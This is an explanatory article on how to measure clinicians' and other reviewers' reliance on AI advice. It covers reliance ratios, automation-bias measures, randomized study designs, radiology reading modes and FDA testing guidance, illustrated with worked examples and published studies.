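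The second error in the best-fitting model explains why the AI sometimes made radiologists' judgments worse. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Automation neglect can't explain the decline, because someone who adjusts their judgment too little in the right direction still does better than someone who doesn't adjust it.

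Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one of them a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that estimate is evidence of disease, because it is above the 10% rate. But if the radiologist has noticed a shadow and already puts the chance at 50%, and the AI usually gives around 60% to images with such a shadow, then 30% is reassuringly low and the radiologist should lower their estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's treats the 30% as new evidence of disease and, with the estimated weights, raises their estimate to about 59%.

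The data showed a similar pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it, whereas a Bayesian would have given lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and seeing the AI's prediction increased their error in those readings. In another 25%, ignoring the overlap would move radiologists in the right direction without overshooting, and there the AI reduced their error by more than twice as much. In the rest, it could make them overshoot, and on average they did slightly worse with the AI.

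Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. A higher b would help where they moved too little, but it would take them further from the right answer where they moved in the wrong direction.

The evidence for the two errors is less direct than the evidence that accuracy didn't improve. The researchers did not preregister their method for choosing between models of updating, and the method assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture whatever the radiologist saw in the image that the AI also used. The weights varied between radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the AI. A more accurate AI than CheXpert would deserve more weight, and radiologists who had worked with it for years might learn when to believe it.

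If radiologists keep behaving as they did here, though, showing them the AI's predictions would rarely be best. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases to give to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with the AI. For airspace opacity, when missing a diagnosis is very harmful, the best policy involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist works without the AI. If radiologists were Bayesians, the best policy would pair them with the AI far more often.

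### Relying too much or relying in the wrong cases

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall and also misjudged when to believe it. Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate these problems when the reviewer must choose either their own answer or the AI's. They measure each problem by how many correct decisions (or how much of any other payoff) are lost because of it.

Reviewer B, for example, switched to the algorithm in 320 of 400 disagreements. As before, suppose B and the algorithm were both right in 550 of the cases where they agreed from the start, and the algorithm was right in 300 of the disagreements. Suppose also that the case files contain clues about which of them is right. In 300 of the disagreements the clues favor the algorithm, which is right 90% of the time. In the other 100 the clues favor B, and the algorithm is right only 30% of the time.

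| Decision-maker | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the algorithm | 850 |
| Uses every clue and switches 300 times | 890 |
| Uses every clue but must switch 320 times | 882 |
| Reviewer B, who switches 320 times without using the clues | 810 |

Guo and colleagues call the first row the rational baseline, which is what the better of the two sources achieves alone. The second row is the rational benchmark, the most anyone could achieve by choosing between the two answers. B is 80 decisions short of the benchmark. Eight of those are reliance loss, which comes from switching 20 times too many. The other 72 are discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases.

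The researchers then divide each loss by 40, the number of decisions separating the benchmark from the baseline, to get 0.2 and 1.8. Training B to switch less often would recover almost nothing, so B needs to learn what the clues mean.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had led people to rely on it too much. People did follow the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

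In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a similar reliance loss to those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, but a smaller discrimination loss. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from adding their answers to the AI's. An experiment like that can't show much about how well people and AI complement each other.

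The benchmark overstates how well a rational decision-maker could do when every case file is different. The best response calculated for a unique file is just the answer that turned out to be correct, so the rational decision-maker has the benefit of hindsight and people look worse by comparison. Guo and colleagues used this benchmark for their main results, then reached the same conclusions with a stricter one that groups similar cases together.

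Their framework also doesn't cover compromises, such as when a reviewer writes down 40, sees a risk score of 70, and settles on 60. The researchers leave numerical judgments like this to future work. For those, the formula for the best weight shows the loss from a wrong average weight, but measuring discrimination loss would require estimating the best weight in each kind of case.

### What if nobody knows the error rates?

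A police officer doesn't know sJ, sA or r. The officials who use RisCanvi don't even see how accurate it is. Comparing these people with an ideal they had no way to reach may seem unfair.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call people biased only if a rational person could have found the best decision from the information provided. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's judgment, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support the claim.

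Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists more about the AI than most experimenters do, but 50 examples were probably too few for the radiologists to learn how far the AI's errors overlapped with their own. The researchers take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken picture of the AI.

This objection is a good reason not to blame reviewers, but we should still measure how much weight they give the advice. If officers give a score half the weight it deserves, their decisions are less accurate whether or not anyone told them how good it was. If nobody told them, the remedy may be to publish the software's error rates instead of retraining the officers.

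Missing information doesn't fully explain why people discount advice, either. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) gave people identical feedback on the accuracy of past estimates. People tended to average when they combined two other people's estimates, so they apparently saw the value of a second opinion, but they often ignored the advice when they revised their own estimates.

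Reviewers who know nothing about relative accuracy can also take a simple average of their own judgment and the algorithm's. In forecasting, a simple average is often more accurate than one using weights that statisticians have estimated from past errors, because those estimates are unreliable. Correlations between forecasters' errors are so hard to estimate that Bates and Granger suggested ignoring them. In one comparison in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), the simple average had about 3% less squared error than the supposedly optimal weights. The problem is smaller with one reviewer and one algorithm, because there is only one weight to estimate. A simple average is a poor choice if one of the two is known to be much less accurate.

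An agency could estimate the error rates from its own records, but the outcomes may be misleading. If a woman whom VioGén rates as high-risk gets police protection and her husband doesn't attack her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. The agency would also need the judgments officers made before seeing the score. A final judgment may contain some of the software's error, so using it instead would distort both the officer's error spread and the correlation.

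## How can deference be measured in yes-or-no decisions?

The weight of advice needs a scale on which a reviewer can move part of the way. Many reviewed decisions have no such scale, such as whether police protect a woman or whether a doctor orders a biopsy. An analyst could still code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, but the weight of advice in each disagreement would be either 0 or 1, and its average would equal the switch rate.

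To find out whether a reviewer switches in the right cases, an analyst also has to know the correct answers.

### Eight outcomes, four of them disagreements

The first judgment, the advice and the final judgment can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. When there are only two possible answers, the reviewer and the algorithm disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues named the four outcomes that begin this way, and Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set those names beside older ones:

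| First judgment | Advice | Final judgment | Schemmer and colleagues' name | Older name, ignoring the first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance | Over-reliance |
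| Right | Right | Right | None | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | None | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | None | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | Over-reliance |

The older names are still common, used in 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The weakness of these names is that they mark two different rows as "over-reliance". In one, the reviewer gave up a right answer for the algorithm's wrong one. In the other, the reviewer was wrong before seeing any advice and may not have relied on it at all.

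The table works less well when there are more than two possible answers, because a person can switch from one wrong answer to another. In the disease experiment by von Felten and colleagues, participants chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. Someone who first says "cold", is advised "influenza" and switches has followed the advice. If the patient has dengue, this case belongs in the bottom row, and neither of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios includes it.

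### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four disagreement outcomes into two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and correct advice in which the reviewer switched. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a correct first judgment and wrong advice in which the reviewer did not switch.

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

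RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Reviewers A and B each get a new batch of 1,000 cases. This time, each disagrees with the algorithm in 200 cases, and the algorithm is right in 150 of those.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right, reviewer switched | 120 | 98 |
| Algorithm right, reviewer stood firm | 30 | 52 |
| Algorithm wrong, reviewer stood firm | 40 | 18 |
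| Algorithm wrong, reviewer switched | 10 | 32 |
| Switch rate | 65% | 65% |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| RSR | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Correct final judgments out of 200 | 160 | 116 |

Both switched 130 times, so the switch rate can't distinguish them. But A was correct in 160 of the disagreements after switching or staying, and B in only 116. Copying the algorithm every time would have given the correct answer in 150, so A improved on the algorithm and B would have done better to copy it.

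B's ratios also show the problem with B's switching, which had almost nothing to do with whether the algorithm was right. A reviewer who switched at random in 65% of disagreements would, on average, have an RAIR of 0.65, an RSR of 0.35 and 115 correct answers, which is almost exactly B's record.

Anyone who switches at random has an RAIR and an RSR that add up to about 1, whatever the switch rate. A's add up to 1.6 and B's to 1.01. The sum is a quick test of whether a reviewer can tell good advice from bad, but a poor guide to how many decisions are correct. Always copying the algorithm (RAIR of 1, RSR of 0) also gives a sum of 1, yet it gets 34 more decisions right than B because good advice was three times as common as bad.

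Measuring the two ratios separately is useful in experiments because a change that improves one may not affect the other. According to Casolin and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues found that explaining the AI's advice led people to accept more of its good advice (a higher RAIR) but made no significant difference to how well they resisted its bad advice (RSR). In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, with 274 participants, explanations didn't improve either kind of reliance, and those that included examples of similar cases were associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

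### Measures of technology dominance

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, approached the same table from the machine's side. Technology dominance is the influence a system has on its users' decisions, for better or worse. They measure its harmful side with two odds ratios, which some of the same researchers now call automation bias and self-anchoring bias. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, give the current versions. If N is the total number of cases, x the number of cases of incorrect AI reliance and y the number of cases of correct self-reliance, then

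automation bias = [x / (N − x)] / [y / (N − y)]

Self-anchoring bias has the same form, with incorrect self-reliance as x and correct AI reliance as y. Two simpler measures accompany them. Dominance strength is the share of all recommendations after which the reviewer changed an answer. Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes. If neither reviewer changed an answer in the 800 cases where they first agreed with the algorithm, these are the results:

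| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance strength | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Dominance orientation | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Automation bias | 0.24 | 1.80 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The orientation score makes B's judgment look better than it was. The algorithm was right in three quarters of the disagreements, so a person who switched at random would score 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, and B scored 0.51.

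The odds ratios do separate the two reviewers. Campagner and colleagues prefer them to RAIR and RSR partly because they use all N cases instead of only some of the disagreements, which should make the estimates more precise. That advantage seems illusory for a reviewer like B. If B had reviewed 10,000 cases with the same 200 disagreements, the automation bias ratio would be 1.78 instead of 1.80. The extra 9,000 agreements contain no evidence about how B handles wrong advice, and the ratio still depends on the same 32 switches and 18 refusals.

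Campagner and colleagues treat ratios up to about 1 as no significant sign of automation bias, and write that a ratio of 1 corresponds to an RSR of 0. By their formula, it corresponds to an RSR of 0.5. A reviewer with that score gives up half of the right answers that the algorithm contradicts, which many hospitals would call a serious problem.

Their data from four studies of clinicians show why agreement rates are such a weak guide. Radiologists reading knee scans ended up agreeing with a simulated AI 71% of the time, and orthopedists looking for spinal fractures agreed with a real one 72% of the time. But the radiologists switched to the AI's answer after only 3% of its recommendations, compared with 19% for the orthopedists. The radiologists' self-anchoring ratio was 6.94, so they kept a wrong answer against correct advice several times as often as they gave it up. (The fracture figures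 come from seven orthopedists and 12 images, so they are rough.)

Campagner and colleagues use the term "deference strength" for the share of recommendations after which people switched to the AI's answer. Like "self-anchoring", the term implies a cause that nobody observed.

### Pathologists who gave up correct answers

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, because genetic tests need enough tumor DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25% tumor cells. If a pathologist judges a sample to be above that threshold when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

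Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate this percentage for 20 images. Two weeks later the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working model whose estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and far off for many of the others.

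To get a yes-or-no decision, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%. The experts made 560 estimates with the AI and switched to its side of the threshold in 67 of them. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these switches and abandoned a correct answer in 38, a net loss of nine correct classifications. The AI still made the percentage estimates more accurate on average. Without the countdown, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

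The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. But the 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those in which the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. RSR divides by only the cases in which the expert was right and the AI was wrong. If there were 76 such cases, the experts gave in to the AI in half of them, and if there were 190, they gave in to it in a fifth.

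Time pressure did not change the number of abandoned answers, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. The mean error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and the researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. With so few cases and such varied errors, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the experts moved further toward the AI when they were short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, extended the analysis with a variant of the WOA, which averaged 0.54 under the countdown and 0.48 without it. They interpret this as stronger anchoring, but the experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown. Less accurate first judgments deserve less weight, so some of the extra movement may have been justified.

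### Other reasons for a switch

The outcome table can't establish that the 38 abandoned answers were all cases of anchoring or automation bias. When there are only two answers, a reviewer who changes an answer that differed from the advice always ends up agreeing with the advice, whatever the reason for the change. A pathologist who says 24% one day and 27% two weeks later has crossed the threshold, and might have done so without any AI.

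Rosbach and colleagues had no group that estimated the percentages twice without the AI, so nobody knows how many of the 38 switches and 29 corrections would have happened anyway. In the example, suppose reviewers who look at a case again without advice change one answer in ten. Even without advice, A would then have changed five of the 50 right answers that the algorithm contradicted, which is half of A's ten mistaken switches. The same rate would account for five of B's 32 mistaken switches.

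Such changes occur in practice. When radiologists in the knee scan study changed their answers, they ended up agreeing with the AI only about half the time.

A reviewer who switches because of the advice isn't necessarily anchored, since they may have had good reason to trust the algorithm. Reviewers can also be anchored without switching. For example, someone who was 90% sure that a man was dangerous and is 55% sure after seeing a low score still answers "dangerous".

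A group that takes a second look without advice would account for the spontaneous changes, but it would not separate anchoring from reasonable use of advice. To do that, researchers can randomize the order of judgment and advice, or randomize the advice itself.

### Randomizing who judges first

In this design, researchers randomly assign reviewers to one of two workflows. The judge-first group records a judgment, sees the advice and then makes a final judgment. The AI-first group sees the advice from the start. Both groups get the same cases and the same advice, so apart from chance, any difference between their final judgments comes from the workflow.

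Suppose that the advice is wrong in a set of cases, and that these are the shares of wrong answers:

| Judgment | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Judge-first group, before the advice | 20% |
| Judge-first group, after the advice | 30% |
| AI-first group | 40% |

Because the groups were assigned at random, the judge-first group's first judgments show roughly how the AI-first group would have done without advice. Seeing the wrong advice from the start therefore raised the error rate from 20% to 40%, and judging first would have prevented half of that increase.

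The comparison can reveal anchoring because the advice contains the same information whether it arrives early or late. A reviewer who responded only to that information would reach the same final judgment in both workflows. If the groups' final judgments differ, something besides the information affected at least one group. Reviewers may have anchored on the algorithm's answer in the AI-first group or on their own answer in the judge-first group, and the difference alone doesn't show which. The judge-first group also looks at each case twice, so a fair test would give the AI-first group a second look too.

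Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, used both common versions of the design. They randomly divided 44 readers of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) into a judge-first group of 21 and an AI-first group of 23. In their study of knee scans, each of 12 radiologists instead worked judge-first on 120 cases and AI-first on another 120. Using the same people in both workflows removes differences in skill, but habits from one workflow can carry over to the other. (The AI-first workflow was the more accurate in both studies, which surprised the researchers.)

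The design assumes that the first judgments are unaided, which may not hold in a long session. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of their AI could influence participants' answers before they saw its next piece of advice. The design also assumes that AI-first reviewers don't quietly make up their minds before looking at the advice. If they do, the two workflows are nearly the same. The design gives results only for groups. Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance requires each person's own prediction, which an AI-first reviewer never records.

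### Randomizing the advice

The other tool varies the advice instead of the order. Researchers randomly show some reviewers "high risk" and others "low risk" on the same file. If 70% of those who saw "high risk" choose it, compared with 40% of those who saw "low risk", the difference in advice raised the share choosing "high risk" by 30 percentage points.

If nobody reacts against the advice by choosing the opposite, that figure means that about 40% of reviewers would answer "high" whatever the screen showed, 30% would answer "low" whatever it showed, and 30% would give whichever answer the algorithm gave. Reviewers don't need to give a first judgment, so being asked for one can't have changed their behavior. Spontaneous changes of mind don't distort the comparison either, because they are equally likely in both groups.

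Altering the advice also lets researchers measure deference in cases where the reviewer initially agreed with the algorithm, which the outcome table can't include. They can reverse the output for half of the reviewers to see how many would have followed the opposite advice.

This identifies influence, but to show anchoring, researchers also need to know how much movement the advice justified. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration, the anchor was irrelevant to the question, so any movement toward it was too much. An algorithm's advice is usually relevant, so researchers have to calculate the justified response from its error rates or combine the two tools. For example, if reversing the advice moves the answers by 30 points when the advice comes first and by 20 when it follows a first judgment, the extra 10 points come from the order rather than the information.

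The main assumption is that reviewers find the altered advice believable. An officer who sees "low risk" beside a list of death threats may stop trusting the software, and then her later answers no longer show how she normally treats it. An agency also can't test officers on live cases by telling them that a dangerous man is harmless, so it would have to use closed cases, which officers may handle less carefully.

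In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) varied the advice people received without making any of it up. Participants made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with advice from simple models drawn at random from a pool of 30 to 36. Every model in the pool was right in exactly 35 of 50 test cases, but not always the same ones, so two participants could see opposite advice on the same defendant from equally accurate models. Tsuchiya and Baba were studying how people use several AI advisors at once, but the same approach would suit a study of deference. However, each prediction came with its own explanation, so the explanation varied along with the answer. Cases in which all the models agree would also contribute nothing, because the advice would not vary.

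### Confidence in the first answer

An easier addition is to ask reviewers how sure they are of their first judgment. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with 27 people who chose the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that contradicted their own (an odds ratio of 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.75). If someone with a confidence of 3 had an even chance of switching, that chance would be about 37% at a confidence of 4 and 25% at 5.

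This behavior is sensible if confidence is a good sign of being right, but it may not have been here. The participants solved only 37% of the puzzles alone, yet their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. The interface displayed the AI's accuracy, about 76%, but participants still got only 50% right after seeing its answers. Some were probably sticking to wrong answers they felt sure about.

The analysis was exploratory, and confidence wasn't randomized, so the puzzles that made people unsure may have differed in other ways. The pathologists showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Those who were more confident in an unaided estimate moved slightly less toward the AI, a result of borderline statistical significance.

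Confidence ratings can still make the outcome table more informative. If A's most confident first judgments are usually right and A rarely abandons them, A is probably using real knowledge of the cases. If B also rarely abandons confident first judgments, but they are no more accurate than B's others, attachment to the first answer is a more likely explanation.

### Few cases, disputed answers and silent agreement

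RSR uses only the cases in which the reviewer was right and the algorithm was wrong, and a good algorithm produces few of them. A's RSR of 0.80 comes from 50 cases out of 1,000, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. Experiments often have far fewer such cases. In the electrocardiogram study, each reader saw 20 cases, and the AI was wrong in six. Novices were right 45% of the time without help, so a typical novice had perhaps three chances to resist wrong advice. To measure one officer's RSR, an agency could need thousands of that officer's cases.

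Both ratios also require a correct answer to compare with, and errors in that answer distort RSR more. Suppose the official record is wrong in a random tenth of A's 200 disagreements. The analyst then counts 60 algorithm errors, but in 15 of those the algorithm was right, and A was usually right to switch. A's RSR drops from 0.80 to 0.65, which makes A look noticeably more gullible, while the RAIR barely changes, from 0.80 to 0.78. In the pathology study, a small error in the reference percentage could make a right answer count as wrong if the sample was close to 25%.

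Switch rates don't have this problem, and neither do the randomized comparisons when they are used only to measure how much the advice influenced people. Judging whether that influence did harm still requires knowing the correct answers.

Cases where the reviewer and the algorithm agree from the start remain the hardest to use. Campagner and colleagues try to include them by measuring changes in confidence. Their score for appropriate reliance rises when a reviewer becomes surer of a shared right answer or less sure of a shared wrong one. But a reviewer can't tell which shared answers are right, and it is natural to grow more confident after any agreement.

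Suppose A and B both react that way, and 700 of each reviewer's 800 initial agreements with the algorithm were correct. A's score is (700 + 160) / 1,000, or 0.86, and B's is (700 + 116) / 1,000, or 0.82. The two reviewers now look almost equally good because most of each score comes from feeling reassured when the algorithm agreed.

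## How does radiology separate a reader's own finding from a prompted one?

A scan can contain several suspicious spots, so a radiologist's report is often a list of findings with their locations. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software may mark a spot the radiologist had already seen or one they had missed, and the two look the same in the finished report. Radiologists tell them apart by controlling when the marks appear on the screen.

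### Reading modes

In *second-reader mode*, the unaided read comes first:

1. The radiologist examines the whole image without CAD and records every suspicious finding.
2. The software displays its marks.
3. The radiologist checks each mark, revises the list and signs the report.

This applies the judge-advisor system to images. Any finding from the first step is the radiologist's own, while one from the third was probably prompted, although the radiologist may have noticed it just by looking again.

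In *concurrent mode*, the marks are on the screen from the start, or the radiologist can turn them on at any time. The report then doesn't show which findings the radiologist would have made alone, so researchers have to compare whole sets of readings. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists in a British lung cancer screening trial either read scans independently or began with the nodules a radiographer had identified. With the radiographer's nodules, they found 91% of all nodules on average, compared with 78% independently, but they also reported more false nodules (0.60 per scan, compared with 0.33).

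In a variant called first-reader CAD, the radiologist also starts from the software's marks. The trial protocol *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography* describes a version in which the radiologist looks at the marked places and then quickly reviews the rest of the colon for anything the software missed. That review is a human check on the software, but it comes after the radiologist has seen the marks and is too quick to count as a full unaided read.

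With *on-request display*, the AI output stays hidden until the radiologist asks for it. If the system logs when the request is made, any finding entered before then is unaided. But a radiologist who asks immediately leaves no first judgment, unless the system requires one. Radiologists also probably ask more often when they are unsure, so comparing cases with and without requests would partly mean comparing hard cases with easy ones. A fair test therefore has to assign the display mode rather than let radiologists choose when to see the output. Gommers, who studies how AI changes the way radiologists look at mammograms (X-rays of the breast), describes such a test in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Her team is comparing AI output shown when the radiologist opens the examination with output shown only on request.

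Some radiologists already recommend judging first as a personal habit. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring.

In a *crossover study*, a research design for testing software, each radiologist reads the same cases twice, once with the software and once without, with a "washout" period between the sessions so that they forget the images. Ideally, half the cases come with the software in the first session and the other half in the second, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Researchers can then compare each concurrent read with an unaided one. But as with the pathologists' two rounds of estimates, some answers may change between sessions for reasons unrelated to the software.

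### Rules against deleting a finding

Some second-reader protocols let radiologists add findings after the software's marks appear but not delete any, which prevents them from dropping a correct finding because the software didn't mark it. Suppose that 100 patients have cancer and a radiologist finds 80 of them unaided. The software marks 60 of those 80 and 10 of the 20 that the radiologist missed. If the radiologist accepts all 10 new marks and deletes nothing, the total rises to 90. If the radiologist can delete, they may begin to doubt the 20 of their own findings that the software didn't mark, and dropping five of them would reduce the total to 85.

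The rule suits software meant to catch oversights. The software here misses 30 cancers in 100, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a patient is healthy. The rule also makes the final report easy to interpret, because the radiologist recorded each finding either before or after the marks appeared and can't have dropped any because of the software.

The disadvantage of this rule is that it also keeps false alarms in the report. A radiologist who looks again and realizes that a "tumor" is only a blood vessel can't remove it. The number of healthy patients wrongly suspected of having cancer therefore can't fall, just as the number of cancers found can't. The rule may also lead radiologists to leave doubtful findings out of the first read and wait to see whether the software marks them. The first read would then no longer show what they think.

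### What the FDA asks for

US regulations require the makers of many CAD products to show that radiologists perform better with the software than without it. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on how to test this. Its recommendations aren't binding, and they cover software that marks suspicious areas but not software that only helps to diagnose them.

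The FDA wants the test to match how radiologists will use the product. For second-reader software, it describes a sequential design, in which the radiologist reads the case unaided and then immediately sees the software's marks. For concurrent software, it describes a crossover with at least four weeks between sessions, unless the company has data to support a different gap. It also recommends randomizing the readers, the cases and the reading conditions. If a company has special rules about changing the first interpretation, such as a ban on deletions, the FDA recommends that it justify them in terms of medical practice.

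The guidance also recommends that radiologists make an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to call a patient back for more tests, and suggests they can then rate how suspicious the case looks. In a sequential study, these responses would provide nearly all the data needed to calculate a switch rate and measure changes in confidence. But the FDA asks companies to report accuracy, not reliance, so a product with good enough marks could pass even if radiologists accepted them indiscriminately.

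One known weakness of the sequential design is that the radiologist spends more time on each case. Suppose a radiologist finds 70 cancers in the first read and 76 after the marks appear. If a second look without marks would have found three more, the software accounts for only three of the six extra cancers. The FDA warns about this when study conditions differ from those in the product's instructions.

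Another weakness is that radiologists expect the second look. They may read less carefully the first time, or hold back doubtful findings, which makes the software seem more helpful than it is. The FDA's remedy is to withhold the software's marks in a random fraction of cases and tell radiologists which ones only after they finish the unaided read, so that they have a reason to treat every first read as final. This doesn't measure the benefit of looking twice, which would require some second looks without marks. The FDA does mention double reading by two clinicians as a possible comparison for second-reader software.

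The unaided reading must also come first in a sequential study, because a reader who has just seen the software's marks can no longer read the image unaided. The study therefore measures what the software adds after a reader has committed to an answer, and attachment to that answer may hide part of the effect. But the two judgments are only minutes apart, so fewer of the changes come from the reader's ordinary inconsistency. A crossover study avoids the fixed order but adds variation between sessions.

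### Second-reader and concurrent modes in CT colonography

In CT colonography, a radiologist searches a scan of the colon for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Boone, Mallett and colleagues analyzed readings by 16 experienced radiologists in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (2015). Each radiologist had read the same 102 scans unaided, in concurrent mode and in second-reader mode. The readings were in random order and at least a month apart. The table shows the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of patients with polyps whom they identified) and specificity (the share of patients without polyps whom they cleared).

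| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 57.5% | 91.0% |
| Concurrent mode | 62.1% | 88.3% |
| Second-reader mode | 64.4% | 89.0% |

To combine sensitivity and specificity, Boone and colleagues used a survey in which the average respondent considered detecting one more patient with a polyp worth six more false alarms. In a screening population where a quarter of people have polyps, that weighting makes a point of specificity worth half a point of sensitivity. The net benefit was 6.0 points in second-reader mode (95% interval 1.2 to 10.5) and 3.2 in concurrent mode (−1.9 to 8.3). Second-reader mode raised the share of polyps of at least 6 millimeters that radiologists found from 51% to 60%, while concurrent mode raised it to 54%.

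The earlier paper on these experienced radiologists, *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection* (2011), concluded that concurrent CAD is less effective. That conclusion seems a little too firm, because the intervals for the two modes overlap heavily. The unaided baseline came from a separate session, so readers couldn't make the software look better by holding findings back for the aided reading. But second-reader mode gives readers an extra look at the images, which may explain some of its advantage.

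In another comparison, seven radiologists with moderate experience read 70 scans. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD boosts polyp detection on CTC for intermediate readers too* (2014), six (86%) improved in second-reader mode and five (71%) in concurrent mode. A difference of one radiologist is too small to justify choosing one mode over the other. Boone and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing significant improvement in both modes, "especially concurrent". Mang, Bogoni and colleagues (2014), in *CT colonography*, also found concurrent mode significantly faster.

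Boone and colleagues also analyzed readings by ten radiologists who were new to CT colonography. In concurrent mode, their sensitivity rose from 39% to 53%, and their average reading time fell from 11.2 minutes to 8.9. Experienced radiologists' reading time rose from 7.9 minutes to 8.7. Boone and colleagues suggest that the newcomers may have paid less attention to unmarked parts of the colon, which would be a form of over-reliance. But the newcomers all read the scans unaided first and with CAD two months later, so some of the extra speed may have come from practice.

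### Sequential and simultaneous presentation in breast ultrasound

The order made a larger difference in a study of diagnosis. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) had three radiologists assess 500 breast lesions on ultrasound images. The lesions were already outlined, so the radiologists didn't have to search for them. They rated the probability of cancer before and after seeing the AI's score. At least four weeks later, they assessed 450 of the lesions with the AI's score on the screen from the start, and the other 50 without AI.

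Barinov and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | Unaided | AI after first rating | AI from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

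The radiologists gained 0.03 on average when they saw the AI's score after making their own assessment, and 0.07 when they saw it first. The AI alone reached 0.865, so on average they would have done better to move further toward its score. Barinov and colleagues suspect that once the radiologists had formed an opinion, they resisted a score that contradicted it. If so, anchoring on their first answers made them less accurate.

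The study can't establish this, because all three radiologists did the sequential readings first. By the second session, they had practiced on the same lesions and learned how the AI scored them. Three readers is also a small sample, and the third radiologist did almost as well in one order as in the other. The study's listed affiliations include Koios Medical, which develops such software.

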